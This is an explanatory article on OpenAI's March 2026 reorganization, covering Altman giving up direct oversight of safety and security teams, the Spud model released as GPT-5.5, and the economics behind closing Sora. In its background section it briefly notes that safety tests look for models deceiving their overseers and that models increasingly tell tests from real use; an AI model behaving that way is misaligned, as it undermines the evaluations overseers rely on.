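# OpenAI's "Spud" model and Sam Altman's withdrawal from direct safety oversight, March 2026

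## What background does the March 2026 announcement need?

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. On March 24, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on supply chains, data centers and raising capital. Palazzolo and Efrati (2026) reported this in The Information's *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. They also reported that Altman told staff OpenAI had completed the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud, and would close its video app, Sora. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, that initial development was pretraining, and OpenAI was renaming its product organization "AGI Deployment". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most valuable human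 work, though definitions differ. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026.

### From pretraining to a released model

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer feeds the network text and other data, has it predict missing or upcoming pieces, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Over a vast number of examples, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. People in the field call these chips, and the processing time on them, compute.

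Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks. Given a question, it may write more questions like it. Post-training makes the model usable, typically in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the behavior it wants. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make its models reason at length before they answer. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the document on testing and safeguards released with the model, OpenAI credits this reasoning with helping its models follow its safety policies. Some of the safety work is therefore part of post-training and has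 to be done before the model is finished.

Reinforcement learning can use far more energy generating a model's attempts at tasks than updating the model. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the larger reasoning model, generating attempts took 87% of the post-training energy. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) each, and the chips that updated the model were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for them. Generating attempts is technically the same job as answering users, so a developer can move chips from a product to a model in post-training. This is relevant to the closure of Sora.

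Developers also test the model alongside this work. Capability tests measure how well it does tasks such as writing code or solving mathematical problems. Safety tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving the people in charge of it. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, according to Bengio and colleagues. They warn that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Results also depend on how the developer runs the model. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same model as GPT-5.5 but with extra compute working in parallel on each answer. OpenAI (2026) mostly applied its GPT-5.5 safety results to Pro, but tested Pro separately where the extra compute might change the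 risks.

In the last stage, serving, the developer connects the model to a chat interface, content filters and tools such as web search, and runs it for users. Every answer takes compute, so the cost grows with use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, and about $5 billion on compute for research and development.

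The end of pretraining is a milestone mainly because the run is long and hard to repeat. The best public timetable is in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which reports about 47 days of pretraining for a 32-billion-parameter model on up to 1,024 chips, followed by about 9 days of post-training. OpenAI's runs are much larger. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips. Completing a run like that gives a company a foundation for several products. Spud's pretraining produced such a foundation. In a summary of training data for European regulators, OpenAI (2026) stated that it had not built GPT-5.5 by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model, and that the same disclosures would cover the later releases in that model's line.

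The work after pretraining may take less time, but it is harder to plan. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is too limited to predict which settings will work. After releasing their reasoning model, they continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and got a better model. The developer therefore has some choice over when to end post-training, and must weigh further gains against the schedule.

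The end of pretraining does not mean that most of the spending is over. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs used 82% of all chip-hours in the Olmo 3 project, and more than 91% in every post-training stage. OpenAI's accounts show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that only about a tenth of the company's 2024 R&D compute went to the final runs behind released models, including both pretraining and post-training. The balance between the two stages may also be shifting. The experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that a small budget is better spent on extra pretraining and that the share for reinforcement learning should rise as the budget grows, although the fitted curves hold only within the range of budgets tested.

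### Safety teams, security teams and reporting lines

The safety teams at an AI company test models for dangerous abilities and behavior and build safeguards against them, such as those meant to stop a chatbot from giving users workable instructions for making a nerve agent. The security teams protect the company's systems, data and model weights from theft and intrusion, including by foreign intelligence services. Theft of the weights is a grave security failure because whoever holds them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

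Safety and security work overlap when the model itself can break into computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, separately from security measures, which limit what AI systems can access or affect. By that definition, security staff have to contain the model as well as keep thieves out. OpenAI still treats the groups as distinct, and names the safety, security and research teams separately as recipients of serious alarms from its monitoring system.

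A reporting line is the chain of managers above a team. The executive at the top sets the team's priorities, divides money, staff and compute among the groups below, has a large say in hiring and promotion, and settles disputes that lower managers cannot. For example, a safety tester might find something odd a week before a planned release and want more time, while the researchers who built the model think the result is noise. The disagreement moves up the chain until it reaches someone with authority over both sides. If safety and research share a boss below the chief executive, that boss can settle it, and the chief executive may never hear of it.

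Altman remained chief executive after March 24, so every team still ultimately reported to him. The safety and security teams no longer did so directly, but through an added layer of management. OpenAI also has formal bodies that review the risks of new models under their own procedures, separate from the ordinary management chain.

### OpenAI in early 2026

OpenAI entered 2026 under a "code red" that Altman had declared in a memo to staff on December 1, 2025. The memo called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through people familiar with it and repeated The Information's report that work on AI agents and advertising would be delayed. Goldman (2025) wrote in Fortune that the immediate cause was Google's new model, Gemini 3, and recalled that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT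 three years earlier. A week after the memo, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the code red would force the company to focus (Nolan, 2025).

OpenAI's main competitors were Google for consumers and Anthropic for businesses. Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI staff, and its Claude models had become popular with programmers and corporate customers. In *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*, a Bloomberg opinion column from two weeks after Altman's message, Olson (2026) wrote that ChatGPT was losing consumer market share to Gemini and that Anthropic was squeezing OpenAI's enterprise business. Olson also wrote that everything was riding on Spud.

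OpenAI's own figures from the same weeks look much stronger. In *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI*, OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. Its coding agent, Codex, had more than 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months before. Business customers brought in more than 40% of revenue, and the company expected them to match consumers by the end of the year. OpenAI was seeking investors when it published these numbers, but they do not contradict Olson's column, since a large lead can still shrink. They also suggest that OpenAI saw its growth in Codex and business customers. Shortly before the reorganization, Fidji Simo, who ran the product organization, said that when new bets work, "like we're seeing now with Codex", the company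 should double down on them and avoid distractions, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

OpenAI was also in the middle of the largest fundraising round in its history when Altman wrote to staff. It announced $110 billion in February and closed the round on March 31 at $122 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the new money. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's share, more than a quarter of the whole round, depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

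That gave OpenAI one more reason to prepare for a stock listing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Turns to Wachtell for Latest Fundraising Round* (2026) mentioned a potential listing later in 2026, and Olson put it in late 2026 or early 2027.

OpenAI needed the money for compute. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* that by November 2025 the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to data centers and chips, while reportedly taking in about $13 billion a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone, some three times its 2025 budget. Revenue had reached $2 billion a month by March. At that rate, a year's sales would cover about half of the year's compute, before any other expenses. Closing that gap is a chief executive's work, and to that extent Altman's stated reason for giving up other duties is believable, but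 it does not explain why he gave up safety and security in particular.

### The people involved

Six executives matter to the events of March 2026. Just before the 24th they held these posts:

- Sam Altman, a cofounder, was chief executive. A reshuffle in March 2025 had turned his attention to research and products and left day-to-day operations to Lightcap, as Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update* reported.
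- Greg Brockman, also a cofounder, was president and led the Scaling group, which secures the computing power to train and run OpenAI's models and makes it work. The security teams moved to this group.
- Mark Chen was chief research officer, and the safety teams moved into his organization. OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) had announced his promotion exactly one year earlier, with a remit to push the frontier in both "capability and safety".
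- Jakub Pachocki was chief scientist, the post that Ilya Sutskever, another cofounder, had held before leaving the company.
- Fidji Simo was chief executive of applications, in charge of the product organization and answerable to Altman.
- Johannes Heidecke was head of safety systems, which made him the manager closest to the daily work of testing models and building safeguards.

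## What did Altman tell staff, and how is it known?

Altman announced the changes to OpenAI's employees on Tuesday, March 24, 2026, at least partly in writing. OpenAI has not published the memo, and no news outlet appears to have printed it in full. The public has only reporters' paraphrases and a few quoted phrases, the longest of which is one short sentence.

Accounts differ on the form of the announcement. The Decoder called it a memo, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it's pulling the plug on Sora* (2026) called it an email. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI told employees about the changes at a meeting that Tuesday. The company may well have sent a message and held a meeting on the same day.

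### Who reported it

Three news organizations seem to have had their own sources. Palazzolo and Efrati's article in The Information was the broadest, and several of the best-known quotations come from it. The article is behind a paywall, so many readers learned its details from summaries such as The Decoder's.

The second account is by journalist Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026) reports the reorganization and the news about Spud without crediting another outlet. Heath wrote it after spending part of March 24 at OpenAI's headquarters. Heath did not explain how the message became known, but the article looks like independent confirmation of most of The Information's report.

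Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal reported the end of Sora, and CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* credited the Journal with reporting it first. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* reproduced the Journal's passage in which Altman announced the changes to staff, "writing that" OpenAI would wind down products using its video models.

Much of the other coverage relied on existing reports. Axios, for example, got a comment from OpenAI about Sora but credited The Information for the news about safety, security and Spud. The number of articles that repeated that news is therefore a poor guide to how many reporters had confirmed it.

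| What Altman told staff | How close the published wording is to Altman's | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has finished pretraining Spud | Paraphrase | The Information; Heath |
| A "very strong model" should follow in "a few weeks" | Quoted phrases | The Information, relayed by The Decoder; Heath, who paraphrased the timing |
| The model can "really accelerate the economy" | Quoted phrase | The Information, relayed by The Decoder; Heath |
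| "Things are moving faster than many of us expected" | Quoted sentence | The Information, relayed by The Decoder |
| Safety moves to the research organization under Chen | Paraphrase | The Information, relayed by Axios; Heath |
| Security moves to the Scaling organization under Brockman | Paraphrase | The Information, relayed by Axios; Heath |
| Altman will work on capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale" | Paraphrase, except for the quoted phrase | The Information; Heath, in paraphrase and without supply chains |
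| Sora will close | Paraphrase | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Pixel Envy; The Information; Heath |
| Simo's product organization becomes "AGI Deployment" | Quoted name, otherwise paraphrase | The Information, relayed by The Decoder; Heath |

### The wording on Spud

The Information reported that OpenAI had completed the "initial development" of Spud. Heath and The Decoder used the more exact term, "pretraining". All three paraphrased Altman, so it is unclear which term he used, but their accounts are consistent. A usable model was still some weeks away.

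The forecast about the economy is known only from quoted fragments, which reporters joined in different ways. The Decoder attributed both parts to OpenAI, reporting that the company expected a "very strong model" within "a few weeks" and that it could "really accelerate the economy". Heath reported that Altman expected the strong model and that "the team" believed it "can really accelerate the economy". The AI Daily Brief combined two of the fragments into one quotation, "a very strong model in a few weeks". The exact wording is therefore uncertain. Heath's version is slightly more cautious because it presents the economic claim as a belief among OpenAI's staff.

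The versions agree on two points that matter for judging the forecast later. Altman wrote about what the model *can* do, which is a weaker claim than a prediction of what it will do. The "few weeks" referred to the model's arrival, and he gave no date for any effect on the economy, at least in the wording that reporters published.

"Things are moving faster than many of us expected" has the weakest sourcing of the well-known quotations, because it goes back to The Information alone. The Decoder reported it as something Altman wrote, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. Without the surrounding sentences, it is unclear whether "things" means AI progress in general, Spud in particular, or OpenAI's business. "Many of us" also allows for the possibility that some colleagues had expected this pace.

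### The wording on safety and security

No direct quotation from Altman about the safety or security teams has been published. Palazzolo and Efrati of The Information wrote that he had "relinquished direct oversight" of them, a phrase many later articles repeated. They reported that Altman gave up the teams "so he can focus" on capital, supply chains and data centers, and Heath similarly wrote that the move freed up time for fundraising and construction. The agreement between the two accounts suggests that Altman gave this reason himself. Neither account includes a reason for putting safety under research and security under Scaling, the part of the decision that critics would later care about most.

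Some widely repeated descriptions of the reorganization came from commentators, not Altman. Heath described Simo's new area as "essentially everything else". The AI Daily Brief went further, inferring that Altman was stepping back from day-to-day commercial strategy and leaving Simo "effectively in the driver's seat". That may be a fair reading of the new structure.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI publicly confirmed the closure of Sora the same day, but the extent of the closure took some hours to become clear. The Journal reported that OpenAI would close both the consumer app and the developer version, and would not support video inside ChatGPT. The Information's opening paragraphs mentioned only the mobile app. OpenAI's announcement on social media first read "We're saying goodbye to Sora", and about an hour later the company changed "Sora" to "the Sora app". Pixel Envy noticed the edit,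 and noticed that OpenAI was still advertising prices for the developer version. Both details cast some doubt on the Journal's report.

A spokesperson then told CBS News that OpenAI had decided to "discontinue Sora in the consumer app and API". An API, or application programming interface, lets outside developers build a model into their own software, so the statement confirmed the Journal's report about the developer version. The statement did not cover video inside ChatGPT. The evidence on that point is the Journal's report and Heath's, which listed the planned ChatGPT integration among the things OpenAI had dropped. OpenAI also confirmed that it and Disney were winding down their Sora partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

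The spokesperson cited growing demand for compute as a reason for closing Sora but did not mention Spud. The Decoder, summarizing The Information, reported that OpenAI was closing Sora partly to free computing capacity for Spud.

OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly at the time on the transfer of safety and security, the new name or Spud. Later reports support the main points all the same:

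- Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, used the codename Spud in another internal memo and predicted that the model would make all of the company's core products "significantly better", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new Spud model will make all its products*.
- On April 3, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) described Simo as head of AGI deployment. Axios based that article on a different internal memo, which it had reviewed itself.
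- In July, Chen told staff which executive the safety teams would report to from then on, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* relayed from Wired. Chen could hardly have given that instruction without authority over the teams.

### Mistaken versions

Retellings of the story introduced several errors, including the claim that Spud was GPT-6 and had a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of two million tokens. The phrases attributed to Altman include neither a version number nor a context length. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 in April, and GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

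Another error was to give March 24, the date of the announcement, as the day pretraining ended. The Information wrote that OpenAI "had completed" the work and Heath wrote that it "has finished", so pretraining ended no later than March 24 and could have ended days or weeks earlier.

SiliconSnark's satirical article *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026) also misstated Chen's title as "Chief Risk Officer". Chen was chief research officer, the title that Axios used on the day and The Next Web used in July. The error probably came from the abbreviation CRO, which can stand for either title and, at OpenAI, could also have meant Dresser, the chief revenue officer. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* gave the correct title but still treated "CRO" as a risk job.

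This error matters because readers who saw the wrong title would have concluded that Altman had handed safety to a specialist in risk, when it had gone to the executive in charge of making the models more capable. A bank's chief risk officer is normally independent of the people taking the risks and has the job of restraining them, whereas a chief research officer runs the teams that build the models.

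Other retellings exaggerated Altman's message. *Welcome to March 25, 2026* (2026), from the enthusiastic newsletter The Innermost Loop, said that OpenAI expected Spud to accelerate the economy "within weeks", which merged the date for the model with the claim about its effects. Intelligibberish wrote that OpenAI was "explicitly" positioning itself for a final push toward AGI. The new name may hint at that, but no published part of Altman's message says it explicitly. The headline of Carlos KiK's blog post, *Sam Altman Stopped Overseeing AI Safety*, dropped the word "direct", although the teams still reported to Altman through Chen and Brockman.

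### First reactions

Much of the early response was about Sora. The AI Daily Brief's March 25 roundup linked to posts by four commentators on the end of the app and to none on the transfer of the safety teams. ThePrimeagen, a programmer and streamer, welcomed the closure because he thought Sora had sped up one of the worst aspects of the new AI economy. Ahmad Osman thought nothing of value had been lost and that OpenAI should put the chips to better use. Pixel Envy was glad to see Sora go but argued that OpenAI had acted because of the cost, not ethical qualms. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) relays the Journal's report that some OpenAI employees had been surprised at how many resources Sora used, given the apparent lack of demand.

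The AI Daily Brief viewed the reorganization favorably and called it the clearest signal yet of how serious OpenAI was about refocusing. It read Altman's claim about the economy as a rallying call to staff as much as a message to outsiders. It also quoted an unnamed observer who thought the claim meant "either AGI or a really confident marketing team".

Most of those who did write about safety were bloggers and satirists. SiliconSnark suggested ways a chief executive could show that safety was a priority, such as attending "at least one safety meeting per quarter", and observed that Altman had "chosen a different path". This was a joke, not based on any reporting about which meetings Altman attended. Carlos KiK conceded that Altman was "kinda right", arguing that AI still advances by brute force, so anyone who wants to improve it or spread it everywhere needs enormous amounts of hardware.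 On that view, getting the hardware is a reasonable use of a chief executive's time, and Carlos KiK found the argument frightening because it made sense.

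## Why did OpenAI close Sora, and what was the freed compute for?

OpenAI closed Sora mainly because the app used scarce chips to make videos that few people paid for, and the company wanted those chips for coding and business products. The decision ended a partnership with Disney that was just over three months old.

### The app's rise and fall

*The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), traced Sora to Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, two researchers who joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that simulate the physical world by generating video. OpenAI previewed their work in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. The app followed at the end of September 2025, with an improved model called Sora 2. Users typed a description and, a few minutes later, got a 10-second clip that could star themselves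 or their friends. OpenAI hoped to build a social network around sharing these clips.

The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, Axios reported, even though users at first needed an invitation. Similarweb, a web and app traffic tracker, estimated that it had roughly a million users soon after the launch but fewer than 500,000 in later months, according to Jin and Toonkel. Dailey, a blogger, cited an estimate from early December that users spent 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok.

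The analytics firms Sensor Tower and Appfigures also tracked Sora's downloads. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, The Verge, 2026) gave Sensor Tower's figures, and *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* (Neowin, 2026) gave Appfigures' figures.

| Month | Downloads in millions, Sensor Tower | Downloads in millions, Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | not given | 0.5 |
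| October 2025 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| November 2025 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| December 2025 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| January 2026 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| February 2026 | 1.4 | not given |
| March 2026, until the closure | 1.1 | not given |

The two firms' figures differ by almost a factor of two, but both peak in November and then fall steeply. Seema Shah of Sensor Tower told Field that the fall was striking because OpenAI was bringing the app to new markets at the time, which should have increased downloads.

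Users also made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. giving invented speeches, until his estate complained and OpenAI removed his likeness. Film studios and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to how Sora handled copyright. Some OpenAI employees worried about safety, and others thought an app built around engagement would hurt the company's brand.

### The Disney deal

Disney agreed in December 2025 to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years, so that Sora users could make videos with them. It also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, show selected Sora videos on Disney+, and become a major customer, providing ChatGPT to its employees. Bloomberg reported that the deal involved stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) but no cash licensing fee.

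OpenAI gave little public sign that it was about to close Sora. According to company changelogs reviewed by TechInformed (2026), it expanded the developer version on March 12 and added a video editor to the app on March 19. On March 23 it published a post about using Sora safely. It was also testing a business version, which Disney expected to introduce in the spring for work such as marketing campaigns and special effects.

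Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the announcement, according to Jin and Toonkel. Altman later said on the podcast Mostly Human that he had warned Bob Iger, who had negotiated the deal as Disney's chief executive, and Iger's successor, Josh D'Amaro. TheWrap reported his account in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. Both accounts can be true if Iger and D'Amaro did not pass the warning on.

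Disney withdrew from the investment before any money changed hands. Altman said OpenAI and Disney were still looking for ways to work together, but Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as effectively dormant and reported that Disney was talking to more than a dozen other partners about AI tools.

OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* (2026) gives April 26 as the end date for the app and website and September 24 for the developer version. The research team kept their jobs and moved to "world simulation", which means building models that predict how objects move and interact. OpenAI wants to use these models to train robots.

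### Why video is expensive

A text model writes its answer one token at a time. Sora was a diffusion transformer, which starts from random noise and refines the entire clip over many passes. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Sora handled a video as one continuous structure in space and time rather than a series of separate frames. A 10-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, and faces, objects and movements have to stay consistent across all of them. Sora kept them consistent by comparing parts of the clip with one another, so the computation grew faster than the length of the video.

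The best-known cost estimate comes from Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, whose figures Forbes published in autumn 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly hemorrhages $15 million/day on AI slop videos* explains his method. Mathivanan assumed that a 10-second clip took 40 minutes of chip time, for example 10 minutes on each of four chips, and that renting a chip cost just under $2 an hour, which comes to about $1.30 a clip. OpenAI charged developers $1 a clip, so the estimate was plausible if the company was selling at or below cost. At GPT-5's list price of $10 for 750,000 words, $1 bought 75,000 words, about the length of a novel.

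### What Sora cost and earned

Forbes estimated that generating Sora videos cost OpenAI nearly $15 million a day, or $5.4 billion a year. It guessed that users made 11.3 million videos a day, assuming that a quarter of an estimated 4.5 million app users made 10 each, and multiplied that by the cost per video. Jin and Toonkel, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported a much lower figure, a loss of roughly $1 million a day.

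The number of users could explain most of the difference. With 500,000 users, as in Similarweb's later data, Forbes's method gives about $1.6 million a day. Ten videos a day may also be too many, since *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the free allowance at about five. With five, the cost falls to $0.8 million a day. The Forbes estimate is therefore a reasonable guess for a very busy app, but Sora was no longer one by March. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) still presented the estimate as current spending. A note from Fudan University made a larger error by stating that Sora had cost more than $5 billion since its launch, because that figure is a yearly rate and the app lasted less than seven months.

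The usual revenue figure for Sora, about $2.1 million over the app's whole life, comes from an Appfigures estimate of in-app purchases. It leaves out what developers paid and subscriptions to ChatGPT's paid plans, which included Sora and, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, brought in most of its revenue. The true figure was higher, but is unlikely to have covered the costs. Peebles, who ran Sora, had called its economics "completely unsustainable" in the autumn, and Altman had doubted that advertising could pay for the compute.

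### What the same chips could earn

The website Live in the Future compared Sora's revenue per dollar of compute with ChatGPT's and found a gap of 2,600 to 1. That calculation set Sora's average revenue against the $15 million peak cost, which exaggerates the gap. With the $1 million figure, it looks like this:

- Sora's $2.1 million over about six months is roughly $11,500 a day. On $1 million of daily compute, that is 1.2 cents for each dollar.
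- OpenAI as a whole had revenue of $25 billion a year in February 2026, according to an estimate in Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026), or $68.5 million a day. If serving customers costs half of that, as Live in the Future assumed, each dollar of compute brings in $2.

The gap is then still about 170 to 1. Chips worth $1 million a day would bring in $2 million a day from text and code, or $730 million a year. At GPT-5's list price, $2 million buys 150 billion words. These revenue figures hold only if customers are waiting for the extra capacity and will pay the average price, which is more likely for a company short of compute than for most companies.

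But $1 million a day is a small sum for OpenAI. At $2 per chip-hour, it is enough to rent about 21,000 chips around the clock. Over a year it comes to $365 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's estimated compute spending for 2026. Closing the app could therefore ease the company's compute shortage only slightly.

Sora used chips for research as well as for running the app, and its researchers were about to train a new video model for use in ChatGPT. OpenAI canceled that run after working out the cost, Jin and Toonkel reported. No estimate of the cost is public, but it may have mattered more to the decision to close Sora than the daily losses, because the new model would have needed chips for training and then for serving a much larger audience.

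### Where the compute went

Spud's pretraining was already over, so OpenAI could use the chips freed from Sora only for post-training Spud, testing it and running it for users, or for other projects. In an interview with Kantrowitz (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), Brockman also described Spud as a new base model with reinforcement learning still to follow.

Jin and Toonkel gave the most specific account of where the chips would go. They wrote that OpenAI needed more compute to power the coding and enterprise products that would run on Spud, which means serving the model to users. Law (2026), in *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud*, wrote that the compute would be used to finish Spud as well as for the enterprise platform. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, citing the Journal, reported that OpenAI had moved Sora's chips to Spud before announcing the closure,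 but Jin and Toonkel's Journal article describes only a need to free them.

The closing dates support the idea that the freed compute was mainly for serving. GPT-5.5 came out three days before the Sora app shut down, and the developer version was due to run for another five months. The chips that made videos for users were therefore not fully free until after Spud was released, although falling use may have freed some of them earlier. Chips set aside for the canceled training run could be reassigned at once and could have helped with post-training or testing.

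OpenAI has not published a breakdown of how it used the freed compute, but its statements suggest the compute was for more than a single model. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company directs compute to wherever it creates the most long-term economic value. Altman said OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies", TheWrap reported. OpenAI may well have used some of Sora's chips for work on later models.

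### Other cuts that spring

Sora was one of several projects that OpenAI dropped or shrank. A week before the Sora announcement, Simo told staff that the company was pausing its "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also moved away from Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, saying the first version had not been flexible enough. It turned to helping people browse instead. OpenAI also reportedly gave lower priority to a planned "adult mode" for sexual conversations, and it abandoned its plans for a social network, which Altman and Brockman discussed in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*.

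Compute does not explain all of these cuts. Handling a purchase takes very little compute, so cutting Instant Checkout mainly freed staff and management attention. OpenAI kept image generation, which does need a lot of chips. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI could keep it because its image generator is built on the same technology as the GPT models, while Sora was a separate branch that needed its own research and engineering. Maintaining both branches was too hard with limited compute. Even the top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, needed more compute than OpenAI had.

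### Altman's work on data centers

Closing a product frees chips within weeks, while a new data center takes years to plan, finance and build. Altman's new duties concerned new data centers. OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to data centers and chips, nearly 60 times its annual revenue at the March rate, although the spending is spread over many years.

Bloomberg Law's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026) reported two weeks before the reorganization that Sachin Katti, whom OpenAI had hired from Intel in November, was partly in charge of the buildout. That left Altman with the financing and the largest deals, including those for electricity. In the same week as the reorganization, he stepped down as chairman of Helion, a nuclear fusion startup, because OpenAI was negotiating to buy its power. The AI Daily Brief gave the proposed amounts as 5 gigawatts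 by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Altman kept a financial interest in Helion but said he was staying out of the negotiations.

The shortage outlasted Sora. In July, Brockman argued in another interview with Kantrowitz that there would never be enough compute to satisfy demand.

### Focus or financial strain?

Altman described the closure as a way to focus. He compared it to OpenAI's decision to drop robotics and other promising projects when GPT-3 began to work, and said that three or six months earlier he had not expected the next models and agents to justify doing so again. Good evidence supports this view. Sora's audience was shrinking, and Sora 2 Pro ranked only 19th on a public leaderboard of video models. Its strongest rivals belonged to Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou, which own huge video platforms that give them a constant supply of training data. Use of Codex was growing by more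 than 70% a month, according to Law.

Others thought OpenAI was under pressure from its investors. Field described the company as frantic to make a profit or at least lose less money, and Jin and Toonkel wrote that it was tightening its spending ahead of a stock listing. Axios added that closing Sora removed a source of copyright and safety disputes before the listing. The AI Daily Brief relayed a report that SoftBank was testing its own borrowing limit to pay for its share of the funding round. A leaked disclosure to investors listed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for money and compute as a major risk.

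However, OpenAI was short of chips rather than cash, and money could not produce more chips by April. Besides the $122 billion round, it had an unused credit line of $4.7 billion, and a year of Sora's reported losses came to 0.3% of the round. The investors' influence is easier to see in what OpenAI chose to cut. A company considering going public had reason to favor products that earned a lot per chip, and Sora probably earned the least per chip of OpenAI's major products.

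Altman also gave a reason unrelated to compute. Çelebi (2026), in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end*, reported his claim that the app could have covered its costs only with addictive features, which he did not want to build. That may help explain why OpenAI closed the app and its feed, but not why it also closed the developer version, which had no feed. OpenAI also still planned to earn money from people's attention. It kept its advertising project, hired a former Meta executive to run it, and prepared to show ads to everyone using ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans.

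## What did renaming the product organization "AGI Deployment" change?

The renaming changed Fidji Simo's title and, as far as published accounts show, little else. No report describes a team or product moving into or out of Simo's organization on March 24, and the new name had no visible effect on OpenAI's contracts. Control of OpenAI's products passed from Simo to Greg Brockman that spring, but in steps that began before the renaming and ended after it.

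### From Applications to AGI Deployment

OpenAI created the organization in May 2025 under the name Applications. Altman told staff in a message that Simo, then chief executive of Instacart and a member of OpenAI's board, would run it (OpenAI, 2025). He said Applications would unite the business and operations staff responsible for bringing the company's research to the public. Research, Compute and Safety Systems would continue to report directly to him, and he planned to give them more attention, but he gave up direct oversight of safety less than 11 months later.

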